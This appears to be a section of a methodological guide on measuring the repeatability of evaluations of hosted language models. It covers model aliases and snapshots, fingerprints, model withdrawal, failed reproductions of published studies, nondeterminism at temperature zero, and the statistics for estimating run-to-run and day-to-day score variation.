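The record should contain the most specific model name available, but providers use similar-looking names for different things. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that points to the newest dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with the 4.6 generation. An undated OpenAI name may well be an alias. OpenAI's *Changelog* records, for example, that gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol. The flagship in OpenAI's *Models* is gpt-6-astra, and its name doesn't show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Evaluators have to look this up and should save a dated copy of the page.

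Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model snapshot, and to give each new version a new name. But the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change. Anthropic expects such updates to only occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior". That may be true on average, but a stricter biology filter could change a biology score substantially.

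OpenAI's promise about pinned models sounds stronger. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company as saying "we won't make changes that impact the outputs", but adds that nobody has yet shown how far this holds in practice. OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* is more cautious and says that necessary changes to model configurations can sometimes affect whether outputs repeat. One way to reconcile the two statements is to read the promise as covering deliberate changes in behaviour but not small numerical ones. Some customers doubt even this narrower promise. A forum user in *Model comparison pages* accuses OpenAI of making "stealth changes" to versioned models, though repeated tests would be needed to support the accusation.

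According to Google's documentation for its Gemini models in late 2025, a stable model name usually kept referring to the same model. Names ending in "latest" switched to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email.

None of these promises covers the whole path from request to answer. They do support the claim, on the provider's word, that the weights stayed the same, which is a good reason to avoid aliases in any run that someone may want to repeat. When an alias is unavoidable or is itself being measured, the model name returned with each response may be the only sign that the alias now points to a different model version.

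### What a fingerprint can show

OpenAI introduced its fingerprint in November 2023, together with the seed parameter. OpenAI (2023) described the fingerprint as an identifier for the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration. It would change when a developer altered the request parameters, or when OpenAI updated the numerical configuration of its servers, which it might do a few times a year. A developer who kept the seed and every other setting the same could expect "mostly deterministic" answers, and a new fingerprint would explain why answers differed.

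OpenAI has since archived that tutorial, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), which applied to only two models. The interface still has the seed and fingerprint fields, but the seed remains "best effort" and the fingerprint is optional. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, tells customers that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint both match.

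Zhu and Zhang measured how the fingerprint field behaves by sending the same 100 ranking requests to four providers, in five sessions on each of two days. Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen returned no fingerprint. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 values in a day, far more than a few changes a year. Pairs of OpenAI answers agreed 85.4% of the time when their fingerprints matched and 88.4% of the time when the fingerprints differed. DeepSeek's fingerprint stayed constant and encoded the software build, the numerical precision and a date, yet repeated answers agreed only 87.9% of the time.

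These percentages come from a strict task, in which swapping any two of the ten candidates counted as disagreement, so accuracy on a multiple-choice test would probably look steadier. The fingerprint is still worth logging. If DeepSeek's single value changed on the day a score dropped, the change could help explain the drop, whereas another new value from OpenAI would mean very little.

### Three levels of identity

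Zhu and Zhang propose that every evaluation state how firmly it has identified the model, on a scale from L0 to L2.

| Level | How the evaluator identifies the model | What the evaluator can claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | By its name alone | How the endpoint behaved during the test |
| L1 | By a snapshot or deployment that the provider has pinned | As for L0, and that the weights were fixed; answers may still vary |
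| L2 | By a hash of the weights, run on the evaluator's own machines with recorded hardware, software and settings for repeatable arithmetic | Much closer agreement between repeats while the server is quiet; exact agreement has to be tested |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. With a hash of the weights, the evaluator can check the model's identity directly. At L1 the evaluator has to rely on the provider's statement that the weights were fixed.

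Evaluations of hosted models can reach L1 at best, and the boundary between L0 and L1 is unclear. Zhu and Zhang place their own two campaigns at L0, although the name of the model they tested ended in a date. A cautious evaluator would claim L1 only if the provider promised in writing that the name refers to fixed weights.

L2 was weaker than they had expected. They first described exact repetition at this level as guaranteed by construction, then tested it on an open-weight model with software designed to give the same result whatever else is in the batch. With the server otherwise idle, 98.7% of well-formed rankings matched between passes. With eight other streams of requests running, the figure fell to 89.3%, only slightly above DeepSeek's 87.9%. When malformed rankings counted as disagreements, it was 83.0%, which is within the range of the four commercial endpoints. The test covered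 only one model on one type of machine, and nobody recorded the version of the graphics driver. Still, it suggests that an evaluator who controls everything has to measure repeatability under a realistic load.

L0 is enough for a claim about the product over time, since users get whatever the name points to at the time. A claim about a snapshot as served needs L1. A claim about fixed weights needs L2 or the developer's cooperation, and a hosted score can support it only indirectly.

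### Withdrawal as the loss of the sample

When a provider withdraws a model, outside evaluators can no longer test it. Nobody can then settle a dispute by measuring again, however good the record is.

Researchers met this problem early with Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it would end access. After protests, it kept the model available to researchers for a time through a special programme. Angermeir and colleagues later tried to repeat a study of code summaries in which most experiments used code-davinci-002, a Codex model. They could not repeat any of those experiments, including the ones that measured the effect of each component of the method separately.

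Providers now give more warning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. The page gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the April 2025 snapshot of o3 and the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5. The GPT-5 snapshot will have been available for about 16 months by then. Customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown "in some cases".

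The date a model is withdrawn can depend on how users access it. OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 but kept them in its API. From that day, evaluators could still test GPT-5.1 through the API but could no longer measure what ChatGPT users had been getting from it.

Evaluation tools disappear as well. OpenAI scheduled its hosted Evals platform, where developers could store and run tests, to close on 30 November 2026. It set the same end date for reusable prompts, which developers could save on its servers and call by name. An evaluator who recorded only the name of a saved prompt would need to copy the text before then. It is therefore safer to keep prompts, questions and scoring code somewhere the provider does not control.

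The notice period before a provider retires a model snapshot is an evaluator's last chance to make extra runs of it and to compare it with the new snapshot using the same harness. Without that comparison, anyone who later compares a 2025 score with a 2027 score will have trouble separating the effect of the new model from the effects of everything else that changed.

Preserving the weights would reduce the loss. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Old models could then be tested again, but the commitment gives outside evaluators no right to test them. It also covers only the weights, and a restored model would run on new hardware behind new filters. Testing it could provide evidence about the weights but could not recreate the snapshot as served in 2025.

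### An attempt to rerun published studies

Angermeir and colleagues tested how much published work on hosted models other people could repeat. They found 78 studies that experimented with large language models in the 2024 proceedings of the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). They added seven papers from a second conference, each with an ACM badge, which certifies that the authors shared their materials. Of the 85 papers, 69 used OpenAI models. Eighteen of those came with code and data that looked complete, but the code ran for only five.

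They ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until they had spent $500. They then checked whether each published value fell within the range containing the middle 95% of their own results. By this test, none of the studies reproduced fully, two reproduced in part and three did not reproduce.

| What the models did | Published values inside the range | Trouble with the model version |
|---|---|---|
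| Translated code between languages | None of those retested | GPT-4 version not stated |
| Summarised code | None of those retested | Codex withdrawn; GPT-3.5 version not stated |
| Wrote text-search patterns | 5 of 26 | One model withdrawn; the paper named a GPT-3.5 version but the code did not |
| Looked for security flaws | About two-thirds | GPT-3.5 version not stated |
| Sorted log messages into templates | 25 of 32 | None reported |

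A missing model version can make a discrepancy hard to explain, as in the study of code translation. The study reported that 79.9% of translations from Python succeeded, but the best of 15 reruns with the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 reached 56%. Chance variation cannot explain a gap of 24 points, since the reruns mostly stayed within about ten points of each other. The original study may have used a different snapshot, or the cause may lie in the language software that Angermeir and colleagues had to rebuild. The published record does not contain enough information to tell which.

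Noisy measurements meet the pass mark more easily. In the study of security flaws, one measure of precision ranged from 50% to 82% over the 30 reruns, so almost any published value would have passed. In the study of log messages, one published score of 0.857 failed because the reruns gave 0.862. The second result is far more useful to a reader, but a count of passes and failures does not show this. Reporting the size of each difference beside the repeatability limit would have been more informative.

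Most of the failures also can't be blamed on hosted models. Thirty-five of the 85 papers shared no code or data, and another 15 shared too little to use. Eight did not name the model tested, and only 29 gave the temperature. Withdrawn models affected at least four of the 18 studies that looked repeatable, and this was the only obstacle specific to commercial models. Reproduction rates are also low across software engineering. When *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) tried 100 sets of shared materials from ICSE papers in general, 14 reproduced the published results, eight without any changes. If each of the 18 language-model studies had had the same 14% chance of being reproduced, the chance of all 18 failing would have been about 7%. The two projects used different criteria, so the comparison is rough, but it means that the failure to reproduce any of the 18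 is weak evidence that hosted models make results harder to reproduce.

Badges were little help, since half of the papers with the ACM's "reusable" badge had incomplete, broken or poorly documented materials a year later. Angermeir and colleagues also found no link between fixing the model version and a successful rerun, though five studies are too few to show one. Their own work is also becoming hard to rerun, because OpenAI listed the two snapshots they used most, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

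### What saved transcripts can still answer

A transcript is the full saved text of what the harness sent and what the model returned. Once a model is no longer available, transcripts are the only part of the experiment that anyone can examine again.

Saved answers can be rescored years later without sending new requests to the model. Zhu and Zhang scored the same 100 repeated rankings in three ways. Agreement was 78% when the whole order had to match, 95% when only the top choice counted, and 98.6% when candidates were compared two at a time. A reader who cares only about the top choice can use the 95% figure. However, rescoring also lets an evaluator pick the most flattering rule after seeing the answers. Zhu and Zhang had fixed the strictest rule in advance, so they reported 78% as the result and the other figures as background.

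Transcripts also expose faults in the harness. The International Network's guide recommends reading them, especially those of failed questions, for formatting errors, misread instructions and refusals that can't be seen in an average score. In all ten sessions, DeepSeek answered one of Zhu and Zhang's requests with a bare list instead of the labelled one specified in the instructions. They scored it as invalid each time, as their rules required. Someone interested only in whether the model could rank the candidates could use the saved text to reverse that decision. In another session, they found from their log that two copies of the program had been running at once. One batch had received 285 requests instead of the planned 100, and they discarded the whole day's results.

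If the grader is itself a hosted model and the provider has withdrawn it, the evaluator cannot grade new answers in the old way. The evaluator can instead grade every answer, new and saved, with a replacement model, so that the same grader has scored them all. Comparing the two graders' judgements of the saved answers then shows how far the change of grader moved the score.

An archive cannot supply new samples, so it cannot show how an answer cut short by a token limit would have ended, what a better prompt would have produced, or what an agent would have done if a tool had returned something else. A later reader can recalculate s_r under a new scoring rule from five saved runs, but cannot calculate it from only one. This is a reason to make repeat runs while the model is still available, even if the first score looks unremarkable.

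All this assumes that other people can access the transcripts. Zhu and Zhang published their derived data but not the raw responses, which they offer on request, subject to a check of the providers' terms of service. They also published a hash of each withheld file, so anyone who obtains a file can confirm that it is unaltered. Evaluators with private benchmarks also have reason to be cautious, because a published transcript contains the question, and a later model may be trained on it.

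## Measuring repeatability by running the same test again

To estimate the repeatability standard deviation, s_r, an evaluator sends the same questions to the same endpoint several times within a short period, changes nothing between runs, and measures how much the scores vary. Scores from a hosted model nearly always vary, because identical requests often get different answers.

### Why identical requests get different answers

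One cause of variation between runs is deliberate random sampling. A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, about one answer in ten will continue with "Lyon". At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so identical requests should get identical answers.

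A model set to temperature zero often gives different answers when the same test is run again. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, quotes Anthropic's documentation as warning that even at this setting "results will not be fully deterministic". The usual explanation comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it gets 100 at every step, because 100.4 rounds to 100. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 100 from the first pair and 0.8 from the second, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

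The order of the additions varies because graphics chips do many of them in parallel. The small programs that run on these chips, called kernels, divide the work differently depending on how much there is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that adds four numbers for each request. With one request in the batch, it gives two numbers to each of two processors, then combines the subtotals. With four requests, there is enough work to keep both processors busy, so each request's numbers go to one processor, which adds them from left to right. The batch size depends on what other customers send at that moment.

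The variation comes from a choice about how to run the server, and engineers can remove it. A server that received exactly the same batch would return the same output. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a common alternative explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, does not apply when a language model generates text. Multiplying the same two large matrices on a graphics chip 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time.

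The tiny rounding differences change the output only when the two most likely tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open-weight Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

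Once two runs differ by one token, the model is continuing a different text in each, and the differences accumulate. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on a small Llama model and then repeated them on a busy server. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after they diverged, most pairs shared almost no further stretch of text.

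Like batch size, splitting long prompts into chunks can change the order of additions. So can reusing stored computation when a new prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this reuse with vLLM, a widely used serving program. The model's raw scores for the next token matched exactly in only 3 of 14 comparisons between a fresh prompt and one the server had partly stored.

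A model's wording can change between runs with little effect on its score. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave a mid-sized Qwen model the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, at temperature zero and under three levels of load. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because the changes largely cancelled out. Most of these problems are easy for the model, though, and a harder benchmark could have more answers that a small variation would change.

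### What it costs to remove the variation

The direct remedy is to write batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. These kernels are slower because they give up the fastest way of dividing the work. In a small test by Thinking Machines Lab, the time to answer 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved kernel.

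vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, have since added deterministic modes based on this idea. In SGLang, Gond and colleagues found that when one request out of eleven needed a deterministic answer, all eleven had to go through the slow kernels. Total output fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with batch-invariant kernels.

Several designs from 2026 add much less overhead. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens the fast way, recompute them in a batch of fixed shape, and redo any that differ. Only requests that need determinism go through this check. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt by itself and then pad every batch to the same size, which gave 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels but fix in advance which ones the server may choose. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token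 as a normal server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. *BlockLock* (2026) reports an overhead of only 0.5% to 0.8%, but this was measured against a simple form of batching, with four requests at a time and 64-token answers, conditions very different from those of a busy commercial service.

A deterministic mode may also fail to give identical results. Qin and colleagues tested vLLM's deterministic mode on two small models. On Llama 3.1 8B, it gave identical results in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, with the same attention kernel, results matched in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the server split the prompt differently. Their own serving program, Vosti, which they designed together with a formal proof of determinism, gave identical results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it ran more slowly than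 the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

At least one provider has built the necessary kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese company's technical report on its models, describes batch-invariant kernels with "minimal performance overhead". But when Zhu and Zhang sent repeated requests to a V4 model through a hosted endpoint, only 87.9% of the rankings agreed. Either the endpoint was not using those kernels or something else in the serving stack varied.

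### The variance of a run's score

Evaluators can calculate s_r without knowing which of these causes is responsible. Suppose a benchmark has n questions, and the model has a probability p_i of answering question i correctly on any one attempt. The result, X_i, is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Since X_i² always equals X_i, both have a mean of p_i. The variance of X_i is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, which is p_i − p_i², or p_i(1 − p_i). This is zero for a question the model always or never gets right, and largest, at 0.25, for one it gets right half the time.

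The score is the sum of the results divided by n. If chance affects each question independently, the variances add, and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

s_r² = (1/n²) Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

If a model always solves 300 of a benchmark's 500 questions, never solves 100, and solves each of the other 100 half the time, its expected score is (300 + 50)/500 = 70%. Only the 100 uncertain questions contribute to the sum of the per-question variances, which is 100 × 0.25 = 25. The repeatability standard deviation is therefore s_r = √25/500 = 0.01, or 1.0 percentage point, and the repeatability limit is 2.8 points.

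The standard error that people usually report with a benchmark score is √(0.70 × 0.30/500), or 2.05 points. It is larger because it treats the 500 questions as a random sample of all the questions that the benchmark could have contained. A different sample might have been easier or harder. The quantity under the square root, 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, is the sum of two parts:

- 0.05 is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variation between attempts at the same question
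- 0.16 is the variance of p_i, the variation in difficulty between questions

Running the test again on the same questions involves only the 0.05, and √(0.05/500) gives back the 1.0 point.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Figure to use | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| How much would the score vary if I repeated the run today? | s_r | 1.0 point |
| Is the gap between two runs on these questions too large for chance? | Repeatability limit, 2.8 s_r | 2.8 points |
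| How well would the model do on other questions of this kind? | Usual standard error | 2.05 points, or about ±4 points at 95% confidence |

Confusing these figures can make the uncertainty look too large or too small. Suppose two runs on the same afternoon score 68% and 72%. Someone who multiplied the usual standard error by 2.8 would get a limit of 5.7 points and ignore the 4-point gap, although it is well outside the actual repeatability limit. Someone who used s_r to describe the uncertainty in the model's ability across the whole subject would report ±2 points when it is about ±4.

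Another mistake is to pool the answers from repeated runs as if each came from a new question. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs for each of two prompts. Treating the 495 results from one prompt as independent gave confidence intervals that were typically half the correct width for a claim about new problems and twice the correct width for a claim about those 99 problems. With the correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

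### Estimating s_r from two runs

Nobody knows the true p_i, but two runs are enough for a good estimate of the sum. The evaluator counts the questions that were right in one run and wrong in the other. Call this number D. A question changes in this way with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), so D/2 estimates Σ p_i(1 − p_i), and

s_r ≈ √(D/2)/n

In the example, the results for about 50 of the 100 uncertain questions would change between two runs, so the estimate would be (√25)/500, or 1.0 point again. D would usually fall between 40 and 60, so the estimate would usually fall between 0.9 and 1.1 points.

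The more obvious method is to take the standard deviation of the overall scores, but this needs many more runs than the question-by-question formula. With five runs, the true s_r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Overall scores are still worth checking because the formula assumes that random variation on one question is independent of variation on the others. If an overloaded server cuts many answers short in one run, the overall scores will vary more than the formula predicts, and the evaluator should look for the cause.

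### How many runs to buy

An evaluator might hope to save money by setting the temperature to zero and running the test once or twice. Early evidence supported this. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, gave six models two tests on compass directions, one with 100 questions and one with 5,760, and repeated each test up to 30 times. From k runs they calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range where the average of another k runs should fall:

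average ± t × s × √(2/k)

Here s is the standard deviation of the run scores, and t is a multiplier that starts large and approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. If s is known and k is 1, this becomes the repeatability limit of 2.8s. At temperature zero with a fixed seed, the models rarely needed more than three runs to bring the whole interval below 1 point.

Three runs were enough because those tests asked for one- or two-word answers and the scores hardly varied. With an s of 1.0 point, as in the 500-question example, reaching the same target would take 34 runs. Many runs can also reveal a difference too small to see in a single run. In the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 83.3% through Microsoft's cloud and 84.0% through OpenAI's own service, over 90 runs, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013).

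Setting the temperature to zero helps much less with agents, which work through a task in many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes ten runs of each of 12 configurations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. This setting never reduced the variation between runs and sometimes increased it. In one configuration, the reported variance rose from 0.7% to 1.2%. A likely reason is that one different token early in a task can send the agent to a different file, which changes everything that follows.

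*GYROval* also cites Miller's argument that lowering the temperature can shift variance from between runs to between questions, where repeating the test cannot reduce it. Suppose a test asks for single-token answers, and the model's probability of choosing the right token is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions rises to 1/4. Rerunning the test will show almost no variation, but the score depends more heavily on which questions the benchmark contains. The temperature can also change the score. Blackwell and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on their larger test rose from 55% at the default settings to 59% at temperature zero with a fixed seed.

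The value of extra runs also depends on the claim. For a claim about how the model would do on new questions, Zhou and colleagues give the variance of an average over k runs as

(1/n) × (variance between questions + average variance within questions / k)

More runs reduce only the second term. In the 500-question example, the standard error falls from 2.05 points with one run to 1.84 with five, and no number of runs can bring it below 1.79, a reduction of 13%. In the programming study, the greatest possible reduction was 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, because about 80% of the problems had the same pass or fail result in all five runs.

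New questions help far more than repeats when they are available. Asking 2,500 different questions once each would cut the standard error in the example to 0.92 points, for the same number of answers as five runs of 500. But good questions are expensive to write and check. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs that gives the most precision for the money:

k* = √[(variance within / variance between) × (cost of a question / cost of an answer)]

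By the study's figures, five runs are the best choice when a new question costs about 88 times as much as an answer. The study used a temperature of 0.3 and tasks that the model finished in one reply. Higher temperatures, or more problems of medium difficulty, would make repeated runs more valuable.

A claim about the fixed set of questions has no such floor, because the standard deviation of an average over k runs is s_r/√k, which keeps shrinking as k grows. In the example, the evaluator would need eight runs on each side to bring the limit for comparing two averages down to 1 point, because 2.8/√8 = 0.99. Even then, if the real difference were 1 point, the measured difference would exceed the limit only about half the time, so detecting it reliably would take more runs.

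Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with two or three runs, mainly because a single run cannot show how much of the variance comes from repetition. This is a sensible minimum for almost any evaluation of a hosted model. The evaluator can then use the measured s_r and the smallest difference that matters to decide whether more runs are worth the cost.

### Zhu and Zhang's replay experiments

The most detailed replay data on hosted endpoints come from Zhu and Zhang, whose grading model gave the same ranking for only 78 of 100 identical requests on consecutive days. They first suspected that something had changed overnight. To check, they sent the same 100 requests ten more times, five times on each of two days. Two sessions on the same day agreed on a median of 80.5% of rankings, and two sessions on different days agreed on 80.0%. A second experiment over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%.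 Most of the disagreement was therefore present within a single day, which makes it a matter of repeatability. (Variation over longer periods is a separate question.)

Tests at four providers showed similar behaviour. The median agreement between sessions on the same day was 74.0% for Mistral, 77.5% for Qwen, 85.0% for OpenAI and 87.9% for DeepSeek. All four were well below the 99% that the original study had required. The models differed in size and ability, so these figures can't be used to rank the providers.

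In the self-hosted test described earlier, which used vLLM's batch-invariant mode, disagreement between passes rose under load from 1.28% to 10.75% of well-formed rankings. Gaps in that mode, like those Qin and colleagues found, may explain the increase. Load can therefore produce as much disagreement as Zhu and Zhang saw on commercial endpoints, but this test can't show that load was the cause there.

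The original 78% is also the strictest measure of agreement, because it counts only the rankings that were identical on both days. The same answers agreed on first place 95% of the time and on the order of each pair of candidates 98.6% of the time. The figures differ so much because a ranking of ten candidates contains 45 pairs, and a change to any one pair makes the whole ranking count as different. Of the 4,500 pairs in the 100 rankings, 64 changed order between the two days. These changes fell in 22 rankings, and in 11 of them the only change was that two neighbouring candidates swapped places.

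The task also made disagreement likely. The grader had to rank partly visible solutions to arithmetic problems, and many were almost equally good. This was clearest in an earlier stage of the project, in which each problem had four candidate solutions. In about 84% of problems, all four were right or all four were wrong, so there was little to rank. The smallest gap between two candidates' scores was typically about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while repeating a request typically moved a score by about 0.007, so the ranking of candidates that close together was essentially random. More sampling would not have helped much. In a simulation with 748,000 requests, the rankings failed the project's stability test in all 500 attempts.

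Ordinary benchmarks differ because most of their questions are not near-ties. Even if 22% of the questions in the 500-question example changed between right and wrong, D would be 110 and s_r would be √55/500, or about 1.5 points. For the mathematics problems in Xin and colleagues' experiment, where at most 33 of 1,319 changed, the formula gives no more than 0.3 points. The share of outputs that don't match exactly can therefore look alarming even when the overall score is quite steady.

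### The repeatability of grading models

When a hosted model grades the answers, variation in its grading is part of s_r. An evaluator can measure this variation by saving the answers from one run and grading them several times. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 0.6 points when only the grading is repeated and 1.0 point when the whole run is repeated. If the grading and the answers vary independently, the variation in the answers contributes a standard deviation of √(1.0² − 0.6²) = 0.8 points. Even a perfectly consistent grader would then reduce s_r only from 1.0 to 0.8 points.

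In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked students' physics answers at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. When it had a correct solution to refer to, its average error was 11.0% to 11.2% of the marks at all three temperatures. Individual marks could still have changed between temperatures in ways that cancelled out in the average.

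They also show that a steady grader can be wrong. When the researchers gave it a false solution, the average error was 36% to 37%, again with hardly any change between temperatures. Zhu and Zhang found a similar weakness when they had their grader rank a correct solution against solutions with known mistakes. Overall, the correct one ranked higher 76% to 99% of the time, depending on the size of the mistake. But for one type of large mistake, it ranked higher in only a third of 36 comparisons, and asking the grader again would not have corrected that kind of error.

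When individual grades matter, the evaluator can ask the grader several times and combine the results. Zhu and Zhang simulated this by giving each candidate points for its place in each ranking and adding them up. Two combined rankings agreed exactly 94% of the time when each used three requests, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. The evaluator has to fix the number of requests in advance, because stopping only when the answers agree makes the grader look more reliable than it is. For a score averaged over hundreds of questions, one grade per answer is often enough, since much of the grader's random error averages out.

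### Exact replay or stable averages

People who ask for "repeatable" results may want different things. *Inference for Reasoning Models* distinguishes between getting exactly the same text, the same result on each task, and the same overall statistics. Hosted models can often provide stable statistics already. People disagree about whether providers should also offer exact replay.

One argument against exact replay is that many differences in the text don't matter. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of a program per experiment at temperature zero. All the versions were correct, and they differed in details such as variable names and comments. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, argues that answers at temperature zero should vary only where the model finds two options almost equally likely, and that the resulting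 variation in scores is smaller than the differences between models that the benchmark treats as meaningful.

Exact replay could make a score look more certain than it is. In the 500-question example, a model on a deterministic server would get each of the 100 uncertain questions either right every time or wrong every time. The score might be 68% or 72%, but it would be the same on every run. The measured s_r would be zero, although a trivial change to the prompt could move the score by several points. An evaluator would still have to vary the seed or the wording to find out how much the score depends on chance.

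Averages don't help, however, when the dispute is about a single answer. Suppose a safety tester reports that a model gave dangerous instructions once in 5,000 attempts. If that is the true rate, another 5,000 attempts have a 37% chance of producing no such answer, so failing to reproduce it is weak evidence against the report. Xin and colleagues point out that with exact replay, anyone with the same set-up could run the request again and check the output bit for bit. Exact replay would also make faults in a harness easier to find, because if an output changed after someone edited the code, the edit would be the likely cause.

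Determinism used to face a strong objection because it slowed the service for everyone. That objection is weaker now that the measured overhead can be as low as 4%, and Gond and colleagues have shown that a server can apply determinism only to the requests that need it. It therefore seems reasonable to ask providers for an optional replay mode for audits. Evaluators who report average scores don't need to wait for it, because they can see from a few ordinary runs how much those scores vary.

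Such a mode would work only for a limited time, because the guarantee that Xin and colleagues describe holds only while the model, hardware, serving software and chosen kernel settings stay the same. A routine upgrade could end the guarantee even if the weights had not changed, unless the provider kept the old configuration running.

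## Measuring variation over days and months

Runs made in one afternoon test only what the provider is running that afternoon. If the serving stack changes overnight, scores can agree closely within each day but differ between days. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, whose author works for a company that sells a rival system, reports a small test of 70 prompts, each run five times on each of two consecutive days. Through each of Google's two routes, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five of a day's runs for every prompt. On the second day, the verdict changed for one prompt on one route and two on the other, although the model name stayed the same. Caching can't explain all of this, because on the route with caching turned off, two outputs from the same day differed at most 7% of the time, while two from different days differed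 52% of the time.

An evaluator who tested only on the first day would have measured that day's repeatability correctly but missed the change on the second day. The other 12 deployments in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* showed no verdict changes of this kind, so next-day effects are far from universal. Finding out whether a particular endpoint has one requires testing it on more than one day.

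Intermediate precision applies when one laboratory repeats one procedure over a longer time. ISO's definition, which nlfnorm.cz reproduces, lists four conditions that can vary: time, calibration, operator and equipment. For a hosted model, time means different hours and dates. The account that sends the requests roughly corresponds to the operator, since its settings can affect how the provider processes those requests. Equipment includes the evaluator's machine and, for a claim about a model snapshot as the provider serves it, the provider's servers. Calibration has no close counterpart, except perhaps rechecking a grading model against human marks.

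### A design that separates days from runs

An evaluator can make four runs on each of six days, including a weekend, spread over the period that the result has to cover. Each day has two slots at different hours, with two back-to-back runs in each. The evaluator uses one account for the first slot and another for the second, swapping them each day so that neither is always used during quiet hours. If runs from different slots differ more than back-to-back runs do, the hour or the account matters, and the evaluator should estimate each effect separately.

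Gaps of a few minutes between runs add little variation. *Ask Again* (2026) collected repeated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, mostly within about ten minutes, and found practically no correlation between the time separating two answers and how similar they were.

Evaluators have to keep everything they control the same from day to day. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), the scores of every chatbot tested differed more between consecutive days than between two sets from the same day. But the order of the items also changed each day, and the study concludes that this probably caused the larger differences.

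Repeated runs should also use the same questions. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) reran an older experiment on newly generated games. The effect was 0.070 in the original and 0.053 in the rerun, both clearly above zero, so the finding recurred. But the published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.016 for the difference, which is too large to show whether the later date mattered. Reusing the original games would have removed one source of that noise.

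To split the variance, an evaluator can use the ISO 5725 model, which *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725* (2026) writes out for laboratories, and put days in their place. The score of run j on day i is then

y_ij = m + B_i + e_ij

where B_i is now the effect of the day, and m and e_ij are the general mean and the random error, as before. With k runs a day, the calculation has three steps:

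1. Calculate the variance of the scores within each day and average it over the days. This gives s_r², provided that the slots do not differ.
2. Calculate the variance of the daily averages and subtract s_r²/k, the part that chance variation between runs would produce anyway. This gives the between-day variance, s_day². If the result is negative, use zero.
3. Add the two. The intermediate precision is s_I = √(s_day² + s_r²).

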